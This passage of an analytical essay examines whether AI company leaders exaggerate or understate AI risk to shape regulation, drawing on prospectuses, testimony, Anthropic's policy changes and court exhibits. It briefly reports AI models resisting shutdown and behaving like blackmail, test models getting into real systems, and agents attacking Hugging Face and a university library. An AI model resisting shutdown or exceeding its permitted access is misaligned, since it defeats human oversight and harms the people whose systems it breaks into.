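OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so outsiders can't yet compare the warnings in its filing with those of the other two companies.

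### Why prospectus warnings are weak evidence of belief

A risk warning in a prospectus may not reflect what the company believes, even though lying in one is illegal, because the law is much harder on companies that warn too little than on those that warn too much. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact that it needed to include, and the company is usually liable even if the omission was an honest mistake. A detailed warning helps protect the company because, if the disaster happens, it can say that it warned investors.

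An investor who decided not to buy shares because the warnings were too gloomy has much less recourse. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a retailer claimed that a company had written a pessimistic prospectus to discourage it from buying shares. The US Supreme Court ruled that the retailer could not sue for damages under the main federal rule against securities fraud because it had not bought any shares.

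Investors have also complained about omissions from SpaceX's prospectus. SOC Investment Group objected that the prospectus left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Satter, Wang and Dastin note in their report on the same filing that a company doesn't necessarily expect the outcomes it lists in such a document.

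As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten companies with worried leaders would include an extinction warning, and so would seven in ten with unworried leaders and careful lawyers. A reader who initially thought a company's leaders were equally likely to be worried or unworried should, after reading the warning, raise the probability that they are worried from 50% to only about 56%.

Anthropic's lawyers had a particular reason to be careful about how the prospectus described extinction risk. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reports. If the prospectus had left extinction out, a shareholder suing the company could have cited that post. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question that week of how the lawyers would word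 the risk, and they described it as a concern that unnamed people had raised.

Financial journalists found Anthropic's prospectus astonishingly alarming, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The contrast with Hubinger's post supports him. Hubinger was speaking for himself, though he wrote "we", and a prospectus needs the agreement of directors, lawyers and banks. Even so, Anthropic does seem to have used milder language about extinction for investors than its senior staff use in public. A wish to sell shares explains this better than a wish to avoid regulation, since regulators can read both the prospectus and the staff's public statements.

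The reassurances in a prospectus deserve more weight than the warnings, because the company can be sued if they are false. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the four models that got into real systems during its security tests had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Writing that while holding evidence to the contrary would be reckless. Specific admissions are also more informative than general fears. According to Mills, the company told investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. A company intent on hiding misalignment from the government would not have put this in a public filing with a federal agency.

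### Altman since 2015

Altman has the longest record of statements. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter, collected many of the early ones. In March 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

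That post complicates both sides' arguments. It makes his 2023 proposal hard to dismiss as a pretext he invented for OpenAI. But when he wrote it, he already wanted rules that would help some developers and hinder others, and he went on to found a company that saw itself as one of the good guys.

In January 2023, Sam Altman told an audience of technology investors that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", though he said he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse. That was gloomier than his Senate testimony four months later. Under the inflation account, the testimony should have been gloomier, because senators, unlike investors, could give him a licensing law.

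Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 to testify before the commerce committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approved AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He could say that Cruz was describing something much broader and clumsier, but the licensing Altman had proposed two years earlier was also a form of prior approval.

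Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, wanted to regulate AI, and Cruz did not. At each hearing, Altman largely gave the chairman the answer he hoped for. Altman may have been following a regulatory strategy, or he may have been showing the ordinary tact of a chief executive who needs support from both parties.

His stated view of the danger changed less than his policy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published a month after the second hearing, he wrote that the first step towards a good future was to solve the alignment problem. In July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation, he named three outcomes that frightened him. One was an enemy using superintelligence before anyone could defend against it. The other two involved losing control of AI: AI systems could resist attempts to switch them off, or society could gradually hand over so many decisions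 that AI ended up in charge without trying to take over.

He raised that subject in public, at an event run by a government institution, when he already wanted lighter rules. If the downplaying account were right, we would expect him to have avoided it. If he was bending policy to suit OpenAI in 2025, he did so by opposing strict rules while still admitting the danger. That could be corrosive capture, but it isn't the misstatement of risk alleged in either account.

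By 2026 his emphasis had shifted again. When OpenAI announced that June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, he published a long post about the company's plans. According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), he argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Concentrated power is a real danger, and he had written about it before. Stressing it also suits a company that sells AI to hundreds of millions of people, especially when its main competitor is known for holding models back.

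### Amodei since 2023

Amodei's estimate of the danger has barely changed. On a podcast in 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2025, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and a year later Nolan still reported the original range.

That range included catastrophes short of extinction, though it is often taken to mean the chance that AI destroys humanity. He also counted misuse by people and conflict between countries, as well as models going wrong on their own, so nobody can work out from the range how likely he thinks extinction or misalignment is. Even so, an executive who adjusted his estimate to suit the politics would probably have lowered it in 2025, when the Trump administration was hostile to talk of catastrophe.

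He did stress different risks to different audiences. In July 2023 he testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman two months before. He distinguished short-, medium- and long-term risks and focused on the medium-term risk that within two or three years AI would help people make biological weapons. This fits the downplaying account's claim that companies would rather discuss misuse than misalignment. But a witness with only a few minutes to speak might also choose the danger he thought would come first.

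Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is almost entirely about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and democracy. In it, he explained why he had mostly talked about risk until then. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did, so talking about risk would make more difference. He also thought AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own products.

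He was candid about choosing what to emphasise, and his account supports neither group of critics. Because he chose his subject for its effect, his emphasis did not simply reflect his beliefs. But the effect he described was on how the world handles AI, and he said openly that he thought most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks.

His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the dangers, this time starting with misalignment before turning to terrorism, dictatorship and job losses. He wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, although concern about AI risk had become less fashionable in politics. He also named AI companies themselves as a possible threat, because they control huge data centres and the most capable models and could influence a vast number of users. He would have had little reason to volunteer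 this if he wanted less scrutiny of his own company.

Anthropic kept up its warnings as it prepared to go public. Days after its confidential filing, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its peers worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the limit. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Under the conditions it set, Anthropic would not have to slow down unless everyone else did. But it also had an obvious reason not to raise the idea at all, because it was about to sell shares on the strength of its growth.

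What Anthropic tells investors about speed is harder to reconcile with what it tells Congress. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei's statements to investors and to lawmakers can both be true, although a cynic would say that he promises investors what he tells lawmakers to fear. The statements are compatible if the companies are in a race that none of them can safely leave on its own, as in the economic models of AI competition. Anthropic would then have to pursue self-improvement until a law restrained every company. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors much the same, committing itself to admit outside evaluators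 but treating the rest of Amodei's programme as something the whole industry must do together. Neither audience was told that the danger was small.

### Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang

The heads of some larger technology companies have been far less alarmed. Mark Zuckerberg dismissed fear of an AI takeover in 2016, and in 2017 he said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In a 2024 essay defending Meta's policy of releasing its models' weights, he called unintended catastrophes science fiction scenarios and argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them.

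He sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in an open letter about "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The letter did not mention extinction. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the models improved. His new position also gave Meta a respectable reason to keep its best models to itself, which would be commercially attractive once they had become so expensive to build.

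Satya Nadella has mostly changed the subject. In an interview that *Wired* published in June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, he said he was not at all worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, even if it came quickly, because it could bring abundance to eight billion people. In a podcast interview in February 2025, he argued that the law would hold back dangerous systems, because nobody could deploy one unless a person or company took legal responsibility for it. This assumes the developer would still control the system. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement, so not everyone at the top of the company shared Nadella's calm.

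Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has become more combative. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world. He also said that chief executives who ask governments to regulate AI have a conflict of interest. That is fair, but Huang has one too, because Nvidia would get fewer orders for chips if AI development slowed.

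These men's statements would support the downplaying account only if the men were more worried than they admit, and nothing they are known to have said in private suggests that they are.

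## Whether both accounts can be true

A critic who says that AI companies exaggerate the risks of AI and a critic who says that they understate them can both be right if they are talking about a different company, period, audience or kind of risk. They contradict each other only if all four are the same.

### Company, period, audience and risk

The two accounts could be true of different companies. In May 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement. That December Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said on a podcast that AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us. The Obsolete Newsletter collected many such remarks. Altman could have been overstating the risk he saw while Bezos was understating the risk he saw.

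Altman could also have both exaggerated and understated the risk, at different times. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Almost ten years later, a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI telling humans that they were no longer in charge, and he replied that this didn't seem to be "where things are heading". If his real view stayed somewhere between the two remarks, he exaggerated the risk in 2015 and understated it later.

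A company could also exaggerate the risks to one audience and understate them to another. Evan Hubinger's public warning in September 2026 was far graver than the wording about extinction in Anthropic's prospectus a month later. If the company's leaders held a view somewhere in between, the risk was overstated to the public and understated to investors. The example is imperfect because Hubinger was speaking for himself.

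The most important difference between the two accounts is the kind of risk they concern. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned of "existential risk" in 2023 but, as the newsletter notes, has consistently stressed misuse over misalignment. He also wants America to beat China to artificial general intelligence. Someone who talks like this could overstate extinction risk and understate misalignment risk in the same speech. In the invented example below, misuse and misalignment are the only routes to extinction and never overlap.

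| Route to extinction | Leaders believe | Company states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 5% | 2% | −3 points |
| Misuse | 1% | 8% | +7 points |
| Total | 6% | 10% | +4 points |

A company's estimate of the total risk can be too high while its estimate of the risk from misalignment is too low, but only if it exaggerates misuse by more than it understates misalignment. That condition is hard to meet, and critics who make both accusations rarely argue that it holds. Speakers also blur the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic worries mostly about "hardcore misuse in AI autonomy", which could mean misuse, misalignment or both.

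### What each business should say

Both accounts say that interest drives rhetoric, so a company's business ought to predict what it says.

Rules about releasing weights favour developers of closed models over developers of open-weight models. A diversified technology company can comply with safety rules most cheaply, so it should be the keenest to frighten governments if it wants a barrier to entry. But it also sells AI to cautious customers through dozens of other products, which gives it a reason not to alarm them. A chip seller supplies both incumbents and newcomers, so it loses from almost any rule that reduces the number of developers or the size of their training runs.

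| Business | Examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer of closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Warns about other people's models, supports rules on entry and release, says little about its own models' misbehaviour |
| Open-weight developer | Mistral, Meta until 2025 | Dismisses extinction, warns about a few companies holding power |
| Diversified technology company | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alarmed if it wants barriers to entry, calm if it wants to avoid oversight |
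| Chip seller | Nvidia | Calm about AI, opposed to most rules |

Nvidia fits well. In a *New Yorker* profile from November 2023, Jensen Huang said that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. But in the same profile, he told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, which fits less well. If that were a rule, it would severely restrict his customers, though he may have meant it as a prediction.

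The open-weight developers mostly fit too. When a report on safety practices appeared in July 2026, Mistral complained that the report's approach penalised open-source efforts. It saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet Mistral had signed the whole European code of practice, including the chapter on catastrophic risk, and Meta had refused to sign. Zuckerberg became more cautious about releasing weights in 2025, which fits better because Meta then had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself.

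The diversified companies have mostly expressed little alarm about AI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the benefits of generative AI without mentioning extinction. These statements fit the account in which companies understate risks to avoid oversight better than the one in which they exaggerate risks to create barriers to entry. Google fits this pattern less well. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS in April 2023 that the downside was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing", and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement a month later.

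The predictions are least accurate for developers of closed models. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with the other large firms over the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, so their business position alone can't explain why they disagree.

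Even a close match between a company's views on AI risk and its business interests is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people choose where to work. Someone who is terrified of AI is unlikely to run a chip company, and several of Anthropic's founders had worried about AI safety for years. Beliefs and interests would therefore match across the industry even if every executive were honest. A company whose business changes while its leaders stay the same is a better test, and Meta is the clearest example so far.

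### Rules in the abstract and rules on paper

Altman asked for licensing in 2023, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it wanted relief from state laws. Many critics see a pattern in which companies support regulation until someone drafts it. If they are right, the two accounts could describe successive stages of one strategy, in which companies stress AI's risks while rules are hypothetical and downplay those risks once the rules are concrete.

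The rival explanation is that the leaders changed their minds. A rough test is whether a company still praises regulation in general, as it should if it merely resists actual bills. Leaders who have changed their minds should also talk differently about regulation in general, and should be able to point to something that changed their minds.

OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2024 it fought the California bill while still calling for federal action, as the critics would expect. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring prior approval of AI would be "disastrous", even though Congress was nowhere near passing a law that required it. His general position on regulation had also shifted. Two months later he still described in public his fear of losing control of AI, so any change of mind was more about government than about the danger. The changed political mood in Washington would explain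 the shift as well as a change of mind would.

Anthropic moved the other way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency. By 2026, he thought models such as Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks clear, and he wanted compulsory tests and a government power to block releases, modelled on aircraft regulation.

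Amodei also revised his view of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can check both claims. However, Anthropic's commercial position had also improved by then, and slowing down is more attractive to a company that is ahead.

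So far this looks like a change of mind, and Anthropic also supported bills that others had already written, including SB 53. Its own drafting is the exception. In June, Amodei wrote that any private organisations evaluating models should be authorised and inspected by the government and should follow set standards. The federal draft that leaked in October let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. In his December post, which appeared in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic advocates the same positions in every setting as it does in public, but the draft's rules for evaluators differed from those he had published in June.

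### The end of the pause commitments

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify because critics accuse it of both exaggerating and understating the risks, and sometimes a single text could support both charges. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns of grave danger but also asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about risk in a quasi-religious way. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Sacks could quote the warning as an exaggeration, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely could quote the rest as an understatement.

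The dispute intensified on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

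Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't show they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

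The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets itself nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. One executive explained to *TIME*, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

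That explanation is honest but damaging. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only if others keep developing AI. The company says it had hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time the hardest requirements applied. If so, the pledge depended on others more than many readers realised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless.

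The change doesn't fit either capture account neatly. A company that never believed in the danger would drop a promise once it became a serious constraint, but so would a worried company that couldn't leave the race on its own. And a company trying to play down the risk would be unlikely to announce that it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". The episode does make Anthropic's earlier pledges weaker evidence that it believed in the danger, because a company risks little by making a promise it can withdraw before having to keep it.

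### A statement that both camps could sign

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a signed public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

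The signers include both Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about extinction for years, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart also signed. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

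The statement's wording doesn't show that Anthropic is guilty of both charges. "Self-serving regulation" could mean rules that are too heavy for Anthropic's rivals, which an accelerationist would object to, or rules that are too light for Anthropic, which Soares would object to. The center means the latter. Constantin writes that when the center announced the statement, it accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, weakening its own policy, and presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage. The statement also doesn't accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Its opening sentence works as a criticism only if the company's warning is at least reasonable, because racing towards a harmless technology wouldn't be reckless.

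So the signers all distrust Anthropic's power but may agree on little about the size of the risk. Some compete with the company or depend on open models, although most of the prominent signers are academics with no obvious stake.

### Loud warnings and modest rules

Anthropic's critics point to a real puzzle. Its co-founder Jack Clark recently said that AI might be fully improving itself by next year. Yet the draft bill that the company gave to congressional offices in 2026 would have left later changes to Congress, one of the slowest bodies that could make them. Hashim calls the combination of that forecast and that bill indefensible.

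One reading is that alarm and modest rules belong to a single strategy, in which a company frightens lawmakers and then offers them a law that suits it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) comes close to this reading, observing that the company calls for regulation but backs the bills it prefers, and contrasting its opposition to SB 1047 with its support for the far weaker SB 53. Terry, writing from the right, complains that Amodei wants the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. The leaked draft is the best evidence for this reading. But Lansing leaves out that Anthropic came to favor SB 1047 after legislators amended it, and a company that wanted a single federal law to its liking would have had no reason to promote stricter bills in half a dozen states first.

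Amodei's own explanation is compromise. He says that before SB 53, Anthropic wrote a stronger draft that fed into the bill, and that the bill's author had to weaken it so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He also says that an investor made a Mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright, and that safety advocates attacked the company for settling for too little. On this reading, Anthropic believes its warnings but supports weaker bills than it would like because it thinks those can pass.

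This works well for 2024 and 2025, when the usual alternative was nothing, but badly for October 2026, because the stricter FRONTIER Act was already before Congress. Mowshowitz writes that by then he would have found such a compromise unacceptable even on good terms.

Amodei defends the draft's most disputed feature, the need to persuade a court before blocking a model, on its merits rather than as a compromise. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block releases never has to develop a disciplined procedure and may approve too much, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He concedes that this argument looks self-interested. The argument may be true of some agencies, but he names none, and a judge who demands proof of an imminent catastrophe can also discourage an agency from trying to block a model at all.

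The remaining possibility is that people at Anthropic disagree with each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Hubinger backed him publicly and stayed at Anthropic. Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the share sale. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have misstated anything, is that an alarmed researcher wrote the post, while policy staff with other priorities wrote the draft bill and the chief executive never read it.

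Internal disagreement can't explain Amodei's conduct, however, since he issues some of the loudest warnings and also told his team to turn the company's framework into legislative text. Compromise best explains Anthropic's conduct up to 2025, but the October draft looks more like a mixture of poor supervision and self-protection. Anthropic may still have been following a single strategy of raising alarm and writing the law itself. That explanation has to treat the stronger state bills as cover, which makes it suspiciously easy to fit to contrary evidence.

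### What the combined account must predict

A critic might claim that companies exaggerate extinction risk when this brings rules that protect them, and play down misalignment when this averts oversight. Each claim makes sense on its own, but together they can explain almost anything a company does. The critic can read a warning as exaggeration, a reassurance as downplaying, support for a bill as an attempt to burden rivals, and opposition as an attempt to escape oversight. Even an admission of misconduct can be read as a way to look trustworthy. Behaviour doesn't support a theory that would have fitted the opposite behaviour equally well.

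The combined account can avoid this if its supporters make their predictions before the company speaks. They would have to work out from the text of a bill whether it costs the company more or less than its rivals. If it costs the company less, they would predict that the company will stress the danger and support the bill. If it costs more, they would predict that the company will play down the danger and oppose the bill. They would also predict that a company's rhetoric will change with its business even when the evidence about AI stays the same, and that a company that inflates extinction risk while playing down misalignment will also exaggerate misuse by a wide margin. The account should count as refuted for any company that repeatedly supports rules that cost it more than its rivals and volunteers evidence of misalignment that nobody else could have found.

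The Massachusetts bill shows why the commitment has to come first. Amodei announced that Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, so a law requiring every company to hire evaluators might add less to its costs than to OpenAI's or Google's. A critic can now say that this is why Anthropic broke with the other companies. But a sincere company would also do first what it wants the law to require of everyone, so Anthropic's early start fits both accounts.

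Amodei has promised to support waiting periods that slow AI's improvement of itself, and limits on how fast the frontier advances. Legislation on these measures would be a harder test of the combined account. If that account is right, then while Anthropic is ahead it will back a limit on how fast each company may improve, which would preserve its lead, and find reasons to oppose a ceiling on how capable any model may be. If Congress writes a ceiling and Anthropic endorses it, critics should give up the combined account for that company, at least as far as it concerns the pace of development.

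## What evidence would tell the accounts apart

A company's reaction to a bill is evidence of what it wants from regulation, but not of whether its leaders believe their own warnings and reassurances. Showing that would take evidence of what they think in private. Both capture accounts require that leaders misstate their beliefs about AI risk and that they do so to influence regulation. Critics usually have some evidence of the motive but assume that leaders are misstating their beliefs.

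### Looking for a gap

The most direct evidence would be a message in which a chief executive gives colleagues a different estimate of the risk from the one he gives the public. It would have to concern the same risk and date from about the same time. An email from 2019 can't show that a speech in 2023 was insincere, because the models changed so much in between.

Board papers might be better evidence than messages, because directors make decisions from them and an executive who misleads directors can be fired, whereas people joke, flatter and boast in messages. If a company's directors received a risk estimate of 1% in the month when its chief executive told a legislature 10%, the inflation account would have the evidence it now lacks. The downplaying account would gain similar support if directors received a higher estimate of misalignment risk than the legislature did.

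A confidential staff survey could provide evidence about companies whose leaders say little. It would need to report senior staff's answers separately, because both accounts concern what the leaders believe. An outside body would have to run it, because employees may suspect that their employer can identify them. Petitions and resignation letters are a poor substitute because they include only people willing to speak up. No frontier company is known to have published such a survey.

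Spending is harder to fake than an opinion. Suppose a safety programme costs *S* and removes a fraction *r* of the chance of a disaster that would cost the company *L*. If the leaders put that chance at *b*, the programme pays for itself only if

*b* > *S* / (*rL*).

With invented figures of $500 million for *S*, one tenth for *r* and $100 billion for *L*, the right-hand side is 5%. A company that bought the programme for this reason alone would have to believe the chance of disaster was above 5%, whatever it said in public. But companies also buy safety work to improve their products and attract researchers, so buying it is only weak evidence of that belief. Declining to buy it shows even less, because a firm in a race may neglect safety even if it is very worried.

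The insurance a company buys could help show how much risk it privately expects from misalignment. If it expects its agents to break into other people's computers, it should want more cover than its public statements suggest. It also has to answer the insurer's questions honestly or risk losing the cover. Its insurance would show little about how likely it thinks extinction is, because nobody would be alive to make a claim.

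### What *Musk v. OpenAI* disclosed

The best collection of private documents so far comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, so most of the exhibits are about money and control, but a few are about the dangers of AI.

In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether to start "a Manhattan Project for AI" and added that "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". In October he suggested a safety board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). These private statements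 match what Altman was saying in public that year.

This would be better evidence of Altman's sincerity if he had written to someone other than Musk. People tailor private messages to their readers too, and Musk was already known for his fear of AI. Altman also wanted Musk's money, and the October email asked for a donation of $30 million.

Musk had less need to impress Altman. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He later gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed alarm in private, calling OpenAI's plan to give its technology away "actually very dangerous" in an email that Musk forwarded in January 2016. That was seven years before Hassabis signed the extinction statement, though he was objecting to a competitor's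 strategy.

Of all the exhibits, the reply to Hassabis's email comes closest to showing a gap between private and public statements. OpenAI's leaders had been praising open-source AI in interviews. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, now told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". So the founders had a reason for openness that they didn't advertise, and were more worried about openness than their interviews suggested. But they were trying to attract researchers, and had no regulator in mind. They didn't hide the worry for long either, since two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

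Brockman's private notes received the most attention. In 2017 he asked himself "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and worried that promising Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit would turn out to be a lie. These passages are relevant to his honesty about the company's structure, but they contain no estimate of how dangerous AI is.

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, and it published longer extracts. In one, from a call in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" means existential risk. In the same call, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The conversation evidently included concern about both extinction and appearances. OpenAI chose its extracts too, and anyone who uses court exhibits as evidence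 has to allow for selection by one side or the other.

Colleagues may not know an executive's motives either. That same month Brockman and Sutskever, who had been building a company with Altman for nearly two years, told him they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

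The testimony about Altman's honesty was damaging. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she also said he had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Musk's lawyer put a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo to an expert on non-profits, who said that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

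If Murati is right, Altman treated at least one safety review as an obstacle. That would be equally consistent with two explanations: he exaggerates the danger in public and dismisses it in private, or he fears future models but thinks the current ones are harmless, which is roughly what he told the Senate in 2023. Murati now runs a competing company, although she testified under oath.

The trial could have explored the two men's beliefs further. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut him off. According to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*, she found it ironic that Musk was creating a company "in the exact space" despite the risks.

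The judge let OpenAI's lawyers question Musk about his financial incentive to sue, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI. Critics make much the same accusation against companies that ask for safety laws. The jury did not have to decide whether it was true of Musk, because it found unanimously in May that he had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against anyone's sincerity.

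### What the pending lawsuits could bring out

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs rely partly on the companies' acknowledgements that the technology could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face break-in and lists other incidents, including an agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

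The defendants' answer to the suit would not be good evidence of what they believe, because lawyers choose arguments that might win. Saying that talk of extinction was always speculative would help the critics who accuse them of exaggerating, while standing by that talk would help the plaintiffs.

Documents would be more useful. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can ask for incident logs, safety reviews and the risk estimates that directors saw, and can question executives under oath. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies are knowingly building something that could be catastrophic, so they have a reason to ask what the leaders knew. But California's unfair-competition law generally doesn't require proof that a business intended any wrong,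 so the judge could rule without deciding what anyone believed. The judge could also let the companies keep their documents confidential.

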